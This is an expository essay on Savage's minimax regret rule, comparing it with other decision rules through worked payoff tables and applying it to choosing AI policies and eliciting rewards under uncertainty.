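# Savage's minimax regret criterion and its use in designing robust AI objectives

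## Choosing an act by minimax regret, and what the rival rules would choose

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among options when the chooser can list the ways the world might be but has no probabilities for them. For each option, the chooser works out how far it could fall short, at worst, of the best option in hindsight, then picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. The American statistician Leonard Savage set out the rule in a 1951 article on Abraham Wald's statistical theory; Sinn (1980) also credits Niehans, who published in 1948. Planners have since applied it to flood defences, waste management and climate policy. AI researchers use it to decide how a system should behave when its designers are unsure what to reward, and to choose the situations they train it in.

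An *act* is an option open to the chooser, a *state* is a way the world might be, and a *payoff* is the utility of an act in a state. A chooser who knows the possible states but has no probabilities for them faces a *decision under ignorance*. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) prefers this term to the more common "decision under uncertainty". Without probabilities, the chooser can't compute an act's expected utility, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by the probability of each state.

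Even under "ignorance", the chooser has to know every state and every payoff. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes the listed states as known unknowns. A possibility that nobody listed has no influence on the choice.

An act is *dominated* if another act does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Manski reports a consensus among decision theorists that dominated acts should not be chosen, so the hard part is choosing among the acts that remain.

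### The procedure

Writers usually credit the table below to the mathematician John Milnor. His *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. No act in the table dominates another.

| Payoff | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Best payoff in the state | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

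The chooser first finds the best payoff in each column, shown in the bottom row. An act's *regret* in a state is the best payoff in that column minus the act's own payoff. Its *maximum regret* is the largest regret in its row, and the rule selects the act with the lowest maximum regret.

| Regret | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| a2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
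| a3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

Minimax regret therefore picks a4. In symbols, with u(a, s) for the payoff of act a in state s, the regret is

R(a, s) = max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s),

where b ranges over all the available acts, and the rule picks an act that solves

min_a max_s R(a, s).

Minimax regret selects a4 because it is never more than one unit from the best, even though it is not the best act in any state. Every regret depends on the other acts in the table, so adding or removing an act can change the choice among the rest.

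### Three other answers to the same table

*Laplace's rule* gives every state the same probability and maximizes expected utility. Here a1 averages 1.25 and the other three acts average 1, so the rule picks a1. The best reason for the rule is that a chooser with no evidence favouring one state over another has no reason to weight them unequally. It also uses every number in the table, while its rivals use only the extremes. Sinn defends it on the ground that Savage's later theory, which requires the chooser to supply personal probabilities, leaves open which ones.

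The usual objection to Laplace's rule is that the number of states is arbitrary. If we split s2 into two states with identical payoffs (for example, the same future with high or low rainfall, where rainfall affects nothing), the totals become 7 for a1, 5 for a2, 8 for a3 and 7 for a4. Laplace's rule now selects a3, although only the problem's description has changed. The split doesn't change the choice under maximin, Hurwicz's rule or minimax regret, because a duplicate column adds no new maximum or minimum.

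Gustafsson thinks this objection proves too much. He shows that no rule can be immune to splitting and also satisfy four other conditions that look just as compelling, including transitivity and a strict form of dominance. Minimax regret is immune to splitting but violates two of the four. Sensitivity to splitting is therefore a real drawback of Laplace's rule, but its rivals have other drawbacks.

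*Maximin*, Wald's rule, picks the act whose worst payoff is highest. It chooses a2, which has a payoff of 1 in every state, while every other act has a payoff of 0 in at least one. This guarantee requires no assumption about which state is likely. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, recommends the rule to people in charge of health, security or safety, for whom guaranteeing a minimum outcome may matter more than any gain beyond it.

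*Hurwicz's rule*, which Leonid Hurwicz proposed in February 1951, scores each act by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. If the weight on the best payoff is α, the scores are 2α for a1, 1 for a2, 4α for a3 and 3α for a4. The rule therefore chooses a3 when α is above 1/4 and a2, the maximin choice, when α is below 1/4.

Hurwicz's criterion allows for some optimism and also has axiomatic support. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains Hurwicz's theorem that preferences depend only on each option's best and worst payoffs if they satisfy four mild-looking axioms. Preferences should be transitive and respect a weak form of dominance; it should not matter which states carry which payoffs; and merging two states should change nothing if each option pays the same in one as in the other. This is a serious argument for looking only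 at extremes, but it has the ugly consequence that an act paying 0, 4, 4, 4 is no better than one paying 0, 4, 0, 0.

The table is designed to show that the four rules can each choose a different act. The rules often disagree less than this. In another payoff table, from the review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), Laplace's rule and Hurwicz's rule with α at one half agree on the best act but rank the second and third in opposite order.

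TU Delft's slides suggest that minimax regret suits elected officials, who may have to justify a decision to people who know how things turned out. That explains some of the rule's popularity, but a rule that helps people avoid blame may not help them choose well. The better argument for minimax regret is based on how it treats states in which every act has a bad outcome.

### Losses that no act can avoid

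Suppose s1 now includes a recession that lowers every payoff in that state by 5. The first column becomes −3, −4, −5, −4, and every act now has its worst payoff there. Maximin now selects a1 instead of a2. Hurwicz's rule also changes, now selecting a3 only when α is above 1/2 and a1 when it is below.

The regrets do not change, because the best payoff in s1 has dropped by 5 along with all the others. Minimax regret therefore still picks a4.

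This is the main argument for regret over maximin. No act lets the chooser avoid the recession, so it is hard to see why it should affect the choice. Someone who had probabilities for the states would ignore it whatever they were, since the change lowers the expected utility of every act by the same amount. It would be odd if a person had to consider the recession only because she could not say how likely it was.

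Payoffs here are utilities, so the table should already include any extra value that one more unit has when times are bad. A defender of maximin might appeal to that extra value, but if the table omits it, the fix is to correct the payoffs.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, consider a planner deciding how much electricity generating capacity Britain should build, when one scenario has homes switching to hydrogen heating. That scenario includes the cost of hydrogen infrastructure, which is large, hard to estimate and unrelated to the planner's decision. This cost could determine the choice if the planner minimizes the worst total cost, but a planner who minimizes maximum regret can leave it out, because regret depends only on the differences in cost between the options within each scenario.

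Laplace's rule also passes this test, since every act's average falls by the same amount. The argument therefore counts only against maximin and Hurwicz. Someone who prefers minimax regret to Laplace's rule has to argue from the splitting of states, or from an unwillingness to assign probabilities at all.

Anderson and Zachary also ran a numerical comparison with two scenarios and three options. They drew all six costs independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then averaged the chosen option's cost over the two scenarios. Minimizing the worst cost, which is maximin applied to costs, gave an average of exactly 12/35, or about 0.3429. Minimax regret gave 0.3286 in simulation.

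The gap is only about 4 percent, but there was little room for a bigger one. The test scores each choice by its average cost, which Laplace's rule minimizes. A short calculation puts that rule's score at 0.325, so minimax regret closes about four fifths of the distance between the worst-cost rule and the best possible score. The set-up also helps the worst-cost rule, because neither scenario is worse for every choice. If a large fixed cost is added to one scenario, the worst-cost rule takes only that scenario into account. Its average, leaving out the fixed cost, rises to 0.375, while the average for minimax regret doesn't change. However, the test treats the two scenarios as equally likely, and someone who believed that would need neither rule.

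### Randomized acts and the game against Nature

Letting the chooser randomize between acts, instead of picking just one, can lower maximum regret. Suppose act A pays 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, while act B pays 0 and 2. A's regrets are 0 and 2, and B's are 1 and 0, so B is the better single act, with a maximum regret of 1.

If she plays A with probability p, her expected regret is 1 − p in the first state and 2p in the second. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger is minimized when they are equal, at p = 1/3. Her maximum expected regret then falls from 1 to 2/3.

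When the decision covers many people, the planner can get the same effect by splitting them between the options. Manski works this out for two medical treatments whose average results the evidence only bounds. Write L and U for the lower and upper bounds on each. Giving everyone A risks a regret of U_B − L_A, and giving everyone B risks U_A − L_B. Minimax regret assigns B to the fraction

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

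of patients, and A to the rest. Suppose the standard treatment A cures exactly 50 percent and the new treatment B cures somewhere between 40 and 90 percent. Maximin compares the lower bounds and leaves everyone on A. Minimax regret gives B to four patients in five. At worst the planner then forgoes 8 cures per hundred patients, against 10 if everyone gets B and 40 if everyone gets A. Manski compares the split to not putting all one's eggs in one basket, and the example also shows how maximin can shut out a promising option because its floor is slightly lower.

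Randomizing can also show what minimax regret has in common with ordinary expected utility. Wald noticed that a statistician's problem has the form of a two-person zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. As Giocoli recounts in *From Wald to Savage* (2011), the statistician picks a procedure and a fictitious opponent, Nature, picks the state. Under minimax regret, Nature's winnings are the chooser's regret.

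The order of moves matters. *Scenario-based decision-making for power systems investment planning* (2016) points out that when Savage's rule is applied to single acts, Nature moves after the chooser and knows what she chose. Progress in wind turbines could then slow *because* she had invested heavily in wind. The paper calls it more intuitive for both players to move without seeing each other's choice. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order doesn't matter in a finite game where both players can randomize.

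Nature's best mixture in the example puts probability 2/3 on the first state and 1/3 on the second. Against it, A has an expected regret of 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 and B has 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, so no mixture of the two can have an expected regret below 2/3. The chooser's mixture never has one above 2/3, whatever Nature does. Statisticians call Nature's mixture the *least favourable prior*.

Against this prior, the rule's choice also maximizes expected utility. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) gives the general reason. An act's expected regret is the expected value of the best payoff in each state minus the act's expected payoff. The first term is the same for every act, so minimizing expected regret against a fixed prior is the same as maximizing expected payoff. In the example, A and B both have an expected payoff of 2/3.

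Lim and Park stress that the least favourable prior depends on the criterion and on the available options, so it changes with the problem and not with the evidence. Treating minimax regret as expected utility with a hidden belief is therefore a mistake, or at least requires a strange sort of belief. The prior also does not always determine the choice. Any mixture of A and B does equally well against (2/3, 1/3), including the one that maximin recommends, which plays A *two* thirds of the time.

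In Milnor's table, randomizing can't reduce maximum regret below 1. A least favourable prior gives s1 and s2 probability 1/2 each, so a1, a3 and a4 tie with an expected payoff of 2. Tossing a fair coin between a1 and a3 yields expected payoffs of 1, 3, 0 and 1/2, which match a4 in three states and beat it in the fourth. The coin toss also has a maximum regret of 1, so minimax regret alone doesn't distinguish between them. A chooser who can randomize should therefore discard a4 as dominated before applying the rule.

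### Savage's second thoughts

Wald suggested in 1939 that minimizing the maximum expected loss was a reasonable policy for a statistician without prior probabilities. In a 1951 article, Savage objected that this is far too pessimistic if "loss" means only a low payoff, and proposed measuring loss as the shortfall from the best payoff achievable in each state. He returned to the distinction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), in a section titled "A confusion between loss and negative income". *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems* (2023) traces a line of criticism of maximin from Savage's 1951 article to Manski's work in 2004.

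Savage later abandoned the repaired version. In his book, he had set out to justify the standard statistical methods of the day, including minimax rules, on the basis of personal probability, meaning a person's own degrees of belief. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he admitted that he had found no such justification in the second half, and he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices. By then he held that a reasonable person facing uncertainty should have probabilities and use them.

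That doesn't refute the rule, but it shows that the disagreement is about whether a careful chooser can always come up with probabilities worth acting on. If Savage was right that they can, minimax regret is unnecessary. The case for it depends on there being decisions where any probabilities would be made up, and where it is better to admit this than to rely on them.

### From acts to policies

An AI agent usually makes a long series of choices, each of which affects what it can do next. The standard model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities with which each action leads from one situation to another, and rewards along the way. The *reward function* supplies those rewards; it is the numerical score that designers build the agent to maximize over time. (The literature calls the situations inside an MDP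 "states" as well. They are not the columns of a payoff table.)

A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting in every situation it may meet. Wald's statistician similarly chose a function that fixes in advance which act to take after each possible result of an experiment. If we treat each policy as a single act, we can again write the problem as a table, with one row for each policy. Each entry is the policy's expected total reward.

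The columns depend on what the designers don't know. If they are unsure what the agent should be trying to achieve, each column is a possible reward function, and a policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for that reward function. If they know the goal but not the environment, each column is a possible environment, such as one maze layout. Either way, the table is now enormous, and finding the best payoff in even one column means solving an MDP.

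The invariance to constants carries over, so a maze that yields little reward under any policy does not dominate the choice just because its rewards are low. But the choice does depend on the scale of the payoffs in each state. Multiplying the third column of Milnor's table by four preserves the order of the acts within that state but switches the minimax regret choice from a4 to a2. Likewise, two reward functions that rank every policy identically can produce very different regrets if one uses larger numbers, so designers have to put reward functions on a common scale before comparing regrets across them.

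## Checking whether the rule can be trusted in a given problem

The minimax regret recommendation sometimes changes for reasons that have little to do with the merits of the options. The main causes are well known, and a chooser can test for most of them with arithmetic on the payoff table.

### Check the menu

If Milnor's four-act table gains a fifth act, a5, that pays 5 in s1 and 0 in every other state, the best payoff in s1 rises from 2 to 5. The best payoffs in the other states don't change.

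| Regret | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | **3** |
| a2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| a3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| a4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| a5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The choice moves from a4 to a1. Nobody chooses a5, and its presence doesn't alter what a1 or a4 would pay in any state.

Minimax regret can violate *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the requirement that adding an option nobody chooses not change the choice among the others. This failure is called *menu dependence*. Laplace's rule, maximin and Hurwicz's rule avoid it because they score each act using only the payoffs in its own row.

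The statistician Herman Chernoff argued against minimax regret on this ground in 1954, according to slides from cemmap, a London research centre for econometric methods. He had been working on axioms for such choices for some years, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* notes that Hurwicz took his own axioms from one of Chernoff's discussion papers before Milnor's study appeared. Milnor made the requirement one of his axioms and called it Row Adjunction. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) explain that if a method chooses row X and someone adds row Z, the method may switch to Z but not to any other row. Minimax regret breaks two of the conditions on Gustafsson's list, this one and the requirement to prefer an act to any act it dominates.

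Because of menu dependence, adding an option that minimax regret rejects can still lead to a clearly worse choice. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, describe a delivery robot that has fallen down some stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake is broken, which the client will tolerate, or ten are, which the client won't. Carrying on pays 10,000 in the first case and −10,000 in the second, going back for new cupcakes pays 0 in both, and stopping to check pays 5,001 or −4,999. Under minimax regret, the robot checks, because checking has a maximum regret of 4,999, against 10,000 for each alternative. Adding a gamble that pays 20,000 or −20,000 raises the maximum regret of checking to 14,999, while that of carrying on stays at 10,000. The robot still rejects the gamble, but it now carries on without checking.

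Anyone who can propose options can exploit this. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in even one scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a rival that does much better in that scenario and very badly in all the others. Every option except the rival then has its largest regret in that scenario, and the favoured option's is the smallest because it comes second there. The rival's bad results elsewhere stop the rule from choosing it. In Milnor's table, adding an act with payoffs −1, 6, −1, −1 gets a3 chosen, and adding one with payoffs 0, 0, 4, 0 gets a2 chosen. Adding a5 gets a1 chosen, and a4 is chosen when nothing is added, so adding at most one act can make the rule choose any of the original four.

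This is awkward for public bodies, which like the rule partly because a clear procedure protects them from charges of favouritism. National Grid used minimax regret analysis in deciding each year which reinforcements of Britain's electricity network to start. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs don't affect each other. The rule selects only Y when all three are available, but selects both X and Y if Z is withdrawn. A firm could therefore block a competitor's project by proposing another that won't be built.

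They suggest measuring regret from the median option in each scenario instead of the best one. A single extreme option then has much less influence, and their construction no longer works. But the choice among projects can still depend on a project the planner doesn't select, so this reduces the opportunity for manipulation without removing menu dependence.

Defenders of regret reply that the axiom is too strong. a5 is relevant to someone who cares about missed opportunities, because it made a payoff of 5 available in s1. *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) and *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) derive regret-based rules from axioms, replacing the axiom that fails with a weaker condition. Under that condition, adding an option must change nothing if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good. Such an option never raises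 the best payoff in any state, so it leaves every existing option's regret unchanged.

The weaker condition rules out a common human error. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) describes an experiment in which people could keep $6 or trade it for a good pen. Of 106 people, 36 percent took the pen. When another 115 people could also choose an unattractive pen, 46 percent took the good one. Under minimax regret, adding a decoy that is worse than an existing option in every state can't change the choice.

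It doesn't help against Anderson and Zachary's rival options, because each of those is always the best option in at least one column. In practice, the chooser can find which option has the best payoff in each column. If nobody would take that option, or if its payoff figure comes from an interested party, the chooser should check whether removing it changes the rule's choice.

Anderson and Zachary show that, under mild conditions, a way of combining regrets can avoid menu dependence only if it amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. Given two options x and y, changing a third option can add the same amount to the regrets of both in any one state. If that must never reverse their ranking, only the differences between their regrets can matter, and the ranking has to come from a weighted sum. The weights, scaled to add up to one, are probabilities. Stoye uses violations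 of the axiom to identify *ambiguity*, which here means that the chooser lacks definite probabilities. On this view, menu dependence results from not having a prior, and a chooser who finds it intolerable has a reason to get one.

### Put all the options in one table

Comparing options two at a time can lead minimax regret in a circle.

| Payoff | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 2 |
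| y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If only x and y are available, the best payoffs are 1, 2, 2. The maximum regret is 1 for x and 2 for y, so the rule prefers x. By the same arithmetic it prefers y to z, and z to x.

A planner who compares two options at a time and keeps the winner can therefore get any answer by choosing the order, because the last option to enter always wins. For example, comparing x with y first leaves x to lose to z, while comparing y with z first leaves y to lose to x. Worse, a person who holds y and considers one swap at a time would pay a small fee to move to x, another to move to z, and a third to get back to y.

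Savage was aware of the difficulty, and the chapter of objections in his book has a section titled "The minimax rule does not generate a simple ordering". The defence is that the rule was never meant to give a ranking that holds across menus, and within any fixed menu its ranking is transitive. With all three options in one table, each has a maximum regret of 2 and the rule ranks them equally, which seems right given the symmetry. Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, conclude that regret needs a choice function, which specifies what to choose from each possible menu, instead of a single preference order. That is coherent, but it means minimax regret does not justify a choice reached by screening options in pairs or in rounds.

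Splitting a decision into parts causes a related problem. Suppose a project costs 3 in scenario A and 0 in scenario B, while going without it costs 0 in A and 4 in B. Minimax regret favors doing the project, because the maximum regret is 3 with it and 4 without it. With two such projects whose costs add up, the maximum regret is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both, and 4 for doing one. A reviewer applying the rule would therefore approve both projects if she considered them separately, but only one if she considered them together. I don't think the joint answer is a mistake, since doing only one project hedges between the two scenarios. Minimizing the worst cost gives the same pattern.

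### Check the list of states

Minimax regret doesn't take into account how likely each state is, so a far-fetched scenario can determine the choice. Suppose a planner's regret is the gap, in gigawatts, between the capacity she builds and the capacity that turns out to be needed. If the scenarios require 40, 41, 42, 43 and 50, she builds 45, halfway between the extremes, and the middle three have no influence. Adding a scenario that requires 60 raises her choice to 50.

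Anderson and Zachary prove a general version. If the decision is a choice of n numbers from a continuous range, the regret in each scenario has a single valley, and the best choice is unique, then at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, however many are on the list. At the optimum, no small change to the choice can reduce the regret in all the worst scenarios at once. When n is 1, two scenarios are enough to rule out every such improvement, and for larger n it never takes more than n + 1.

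In 2015 National Grid used 19 scenarios to decide how much generating capacity Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20. Five were core scenarios and 14 were variations, such as a severe winter. The minimax regret answer was 47.8 gigawatts, and it was determined by just two of the variations. National Grid could have changed the other 17 scenarios without affecting the result, provided none became more extreme than those two. In 2021 the government's panel of technical experts was still worried about how extreme the deciding scenarios were.

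The limit of n + 1 doesn't apply when the options are separate projects to accept or reject. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects and five scenarios in which removing any one scenario changes the choice, each time to a different set of projects.

Defenders of minimax regret can fairly say that any rule needs a list of scenarios, and that choosing the outer limits of what could happen may be easier than assigning everything a probability. But the choice of limits is also a contestable judgement. Anderson and Zachary propose a compromise in which the planner groups the extreme scenarios around core ones and requires that no extreme be more probable than its core. The worst case is then a weighted mixture of scenarios, so more of the list affects the answer. At the least, the planner should find out which scenarios are binding and ask whether she would defend those few in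 public.

### Check whether the plan survives new information

A chooser may abandon her plan when an option expires, even if she has learned nothing new about the state. On Monday she has all five acts and plans to take a1. On Tuesday a5 is no longer available. If she redraws the table without it, she switches to a4. She can prevent this by keeping a5 in the table as a forgone opportunity, but then her choice depends partly on an act she can't take. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) examines how far choices can depend on the available opportunities and still be consistent over time.

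Minimax regret avoids one reversal that occurs under maximin. Let f pay 0 and 3 in two states, g pay 1 and 1, and h pay 3 and 0. A coin toss decides whether the chooser picks between f and g or receives h. If she chooses after winning the toss, maximin selects g, which guarantees 1. If she has to commit beforehand, planning on f has expected payoffs of 1.5 and 1.5, while planning on g has 2 and 0.5, so maximin selects f. Minimax regret selects f in both cases. Because she receives h after losing the toss under either plan, h doesn't affect the difference between their payoffs, and the toss halves every regret.

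*Von Neumann–Morgenstern independence* requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, not change which is better. Halpern and Leung show that regret rules satisfy it if the chooser mixes every option on the menu in the same way. Maximin violates independence but ranks two options the same way whatever else is on the menu, whereas minimax regret satisfies independence under that condition but can change its ranking when the menu changes. I don't think either drawback is obviously smaller.

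Evidence about the state creates a harder problem. In a July 2026 paper, Lim and Park call a plan *dynamically consistent* if the chooser still wants to carry it out after seeing the data. Their main example is a medical trial that assigns each patient to one of two treatments by a fair coin toss. The minimax regret plan amounts to subtracting failures from successes in each group and adopting the treatment with the larger difference. Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the standard treatment and 99 of 100 on the new one. The differences are 100 and 98, so the plan keeps the standard treatment, even though 55 percent of patients recovered on it and 99 percent recovered on the new one.

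This is an extreme case, because a fair coin would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly. But Lim and Park also simulated trials with 1,000 patients. In these, the plan rejected treatments that a conventional significance test would accept, and it did so often enough to matter, especially when success rates were close to 0 or 1.

One proposed diagnostic is based on the least favourable prior. In this trial, every such prior assigns probability 1 to the two success rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points, and no data can change that. The estimated difference is 44 points, with a standard error below 2, so only beliefs that nobody would hold after seeing the results would justify following the plan.

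To fix this, Lim and Park have the chooser decide in advance which beliefs she would still consider possible after each result, such as those inside a confidence region. She then minimizes the largest expected regret under those beliefs, averaged over the results she expects to see. Because her plan can specify a separate action for each result, this is equivalent to waiting for the data and then applying minimax regret to the beliefs she still considers possible. In the trial, the new treatment would be better under every belief in any sensible confidence region, so she would adopt it. However, she loses the original guarantee about maximum regret as assessed before the data arrive, and she has to choose the regions.

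Halpern and Leung keep all the hypotheses but give each probability distribution a weight between 0 and 1. The chooser multiplies each act's expected regret under a distribution by that distribution's weight, then picks the act whose largest weighted regret is smallest. After each observation, she adjusts the weights according to how well each distribution predicted it. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and learns that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This has a probability of 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight on ten falls to about 0.39. The maximum weighted regret of carrying on drops from 10,000 to about 3,900, while that of checking stays at 4,999, so the robot sensibly carries on.

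Without weights, the robot would learn nothing useful even from being told that the first 990 were intact, because each hypothesis would still be no more than possible. The method assumes that a stable process generates the observations, and it does not remove menu dependence.

### Compare the answer with what a prior would give

Someone who uses a prior and maximizes expected utility avoids most of these problems. An act's score depends only on its own payoffs, so other options can't affect it and cycles can't arise. A remote scenario counts only in proportion to its probability. If she updates by Bayes' rule, her advance plan is still best after she sees the data. In his 1972 preface, Savage argued that careful study of admissibility, the principle of avoiding dominated procedures, leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities.

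An example from Anderson and Zachary supports him. In three scenarios, option x costs 4, 3 and 3, y costs 0, 5 and 2, and z costs 5, 0 and 0. Minimax regret selects x, but no assignment of probabilities gives x the lowest expected cost. Tossing a coin between y and z has expected costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower than x's costs in every scenario. Like a4 in Milnor's table, x is dominated once the chooser can randomize.

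The difficulty is justifying the prior. A consistent prior can still be inaccurate, and the answer may depend on a number that nobody can defend. With the robot's original three options, checking is best if both hypotheses have a probability of exactly one half. At 51 percent for one broken cupcake the robot should carry on, and at 51 percent for ten it should go back. A Bayesian can answer that the options have nearly equal expected utility at that point, so little is lost by choosing wrongly. That is right if the true probability is near one half, but not if the designers chose one half only because they had no idea what the probability was.

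Hayashi axiomatized a rule between these positions, minimax regret over a set of priors. It reduces to Savage's rule if the set contains every prior, and to expected utility if it contains only one. Suppose the robot's designers can't name a probability for one broken cupcake but are confident that it is between 60 and 80 percent. The largest expected regret is then 4,000 for carrying on, 4,999 for checking and 8,000 for going back, so the designers can recommend carrying on without settling on an exact probability.

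## Choosing a policy, and what to ask the user, when the reward is uncertain

A reward function needs a number for every action in every situation, and people find it hard to give even a few such numbers precisely. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) asked how much information about the rewards a system needs to choose a good policy. Their method uses minimax regret both to choose a policy while the rewards are uncertain and to decide what to ask the user next.

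### Bounds, policies and questions

The user starts by giving a lower and an upper bound for each reward. Every reward function that respects the bounds is *feasible* and becomes one column of the payoff table. That makes infinitely many columns, so nobody can write the table out. Regan and Boutilier instead describe a policy by its visit counts: f(s, a) is the number of times the agent can expect to take action a in situation s, with later visits discounted. The policy's value under a reward function r is r·f, the sum of each reward times its visit count. Its maximum regret is

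MR(f) = max_r max_g (r·g − r·f),

where r ranges over the feasible reward functions and g over all policies.

A computer can minimize maximum regret using a short list of an adversary's replies, each consisting of a reward function and the best policy under it. It finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the list, then searches all the feasible reward functions for the reply that maximizes that policy's regret. If this reply causes no more regret than the worst one already on the list, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the computer adds the reply to the list and repeats.

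Suppose policy X earns 5 for certain and policy Y earns an unknown reward r between 0 and 8. If the computer starts with X, the adversary maximizes regret by choosing r = 8, where Y would have earned 3 more. Y is the best policy if r = 8, but the adversary can respond to Y with r = 0, where X earns 5 more. Considering both values of r, the policy with the lowest maximum regret plays Y with probability 3/8 and has an expected regret of 1.875 in each case. No other value of r gives this policy more regret, so the computer stops.

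If a maximum regret of 1.875 is too high, the system asks the user whether some reward is at least the midpoint of its interval. Either answer halves the interval. Here it asks whether r is at least 4. If the user says no, X is best under every remaining reward function, so maximum regret is zero even though r could still be anything from 0 to 4. If the user says yes, the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0.75, and the user can accept that or answer another question. Whenever the user stops, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than the current maximum regret.

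With many uncertain rewards, the system must also choose which one to ask about. The "current solution" rule multiplies the width of each reward's interval by the number of times the chosen policy, or the adversary's policy, would collect that reward. The system then asks about the reward with the largest product. A reward with an interval of width 4 that a policy collects twice therefore comes before a reward with an interval of width 6 that it collects once. A reward that neither policy collects scores zero, because narrowing its interval would not reduce the maximum regret.

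### How well it worked

Regan and Boutilier tried this on 20 random MDPs with 10 situations and 5 actions each, giving each MDP 50 unknown rewards. Maximum regret fell to zero in under 100 questions on average. At that point, 67.8 percent of the original uncertainty remained, measured by the total width of the intervals. Always asking about the widest interval cut the uncertainty to 15.6 percent but reduced regret more slowly. Under the current solution rule, no questions were asked about most rewards, and up to eight were asked about a few important ones.

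They also tested a problem in which a system divides computing resources between two servers, with 900 situation-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12 percent of the pairs. With maximin policies and the same rule for selecting questions, the questions covered 68 percent. On the random MDPs, the regret method achieved better worst-case payoffs than maximin after the first few questions, because its questions were about rewards that mattered more.

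These are strong results against maximin, but the simulated users never made mistakes. If r is 7 and the user wrongly says it is below 4, the system reports zero regret for X, when its true regret is 2. No later question would reveal the error, because the system has already ruled out the true reward function.

Exact computation was also limited to small MDPs, because finding the adversary's best reply required an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. Letting those variables take fractional values made the search much faster, and the average error in minimax regret stayed well under 10 percent.

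*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) shows how to calculate a policy's regret step by step, from how much each action loses compared with the best one. This gives an efficient exact solution if learning the rewards in one situation would reveal nothing about those in another. Preferences are rarely so independent, since someone who minds one dirty carpet probably minds them all. Treating the rewards as independent lets the adversary combine preferences that no single person would have, and so overstates regret. As a compromise, the paper lets the adversary change the rewards only every n steps. A larger n is more accurate but takes more computation.

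The problem is much easier if the designers have a short list of complete reward functions, know how actions lead from one situation to another, and allow randomized policies. They can then find the best policy for each reward function and use one linear program to find the minimax regret policy.

### The units matter

Rescaling one reward function can change the minimax regret choice, just as rescaling a column of Milnor's table can. Suppose policy A earns 10 under reward function r1 and 0 under r2, while policy B earns 6 and 3.

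| | A's maximum regret | B's maximum regret | Minimax regret picks | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 3 | 4 | A | B |
| r2 doubled | 6 | 4 | B | B |
| 20 added to r2 | 3 | 4 | A | A |

Doubling r2 has a smaller effect when randomizing is allowed, lowering the best probability of playing A from 4/7 to 2/5. Adding 20 to r2 changes only maximin's choice, from B to A, because A's worst payoff rises from 0 to 10 while B's rises only from 3 to 6.

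Regan and Boutilier's users give all their bounds on one scale, which avoids the problem for a single user. The problem returns when the candidate reward functions come from different people or different theories of what is good. Normalizing the reward functions helps only if there is a reason to prefer one normalization. Suppose policy A scores 10 and 0 on two objectives, policy B scores 6 and 10, and the designers don't know whether only the first objective matters or both matter equally. If the weights must add up to one, equal weights are 0.5 each. A's maximum regret is then 3 and B's is 4, so minimax regret picks A. If the squares of the weights must add up to one, equal weights are about 0.71 each. A's maximum regret rises to about 4.24 and B's stays at 4, so minimax regret picks B.

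Planners who use the worst-case payoff must deal with arbitrary constants instead. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) have a robot treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what she wanted. If she tested it only on grass and dirt, it is weak evidence about lava, since a reward function that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests. The robot infers a probability distribution over the true reward function, then plans cautiously. In their grid world, a robot that simply maximized the written reward drove through the lava, while theirs went around it.

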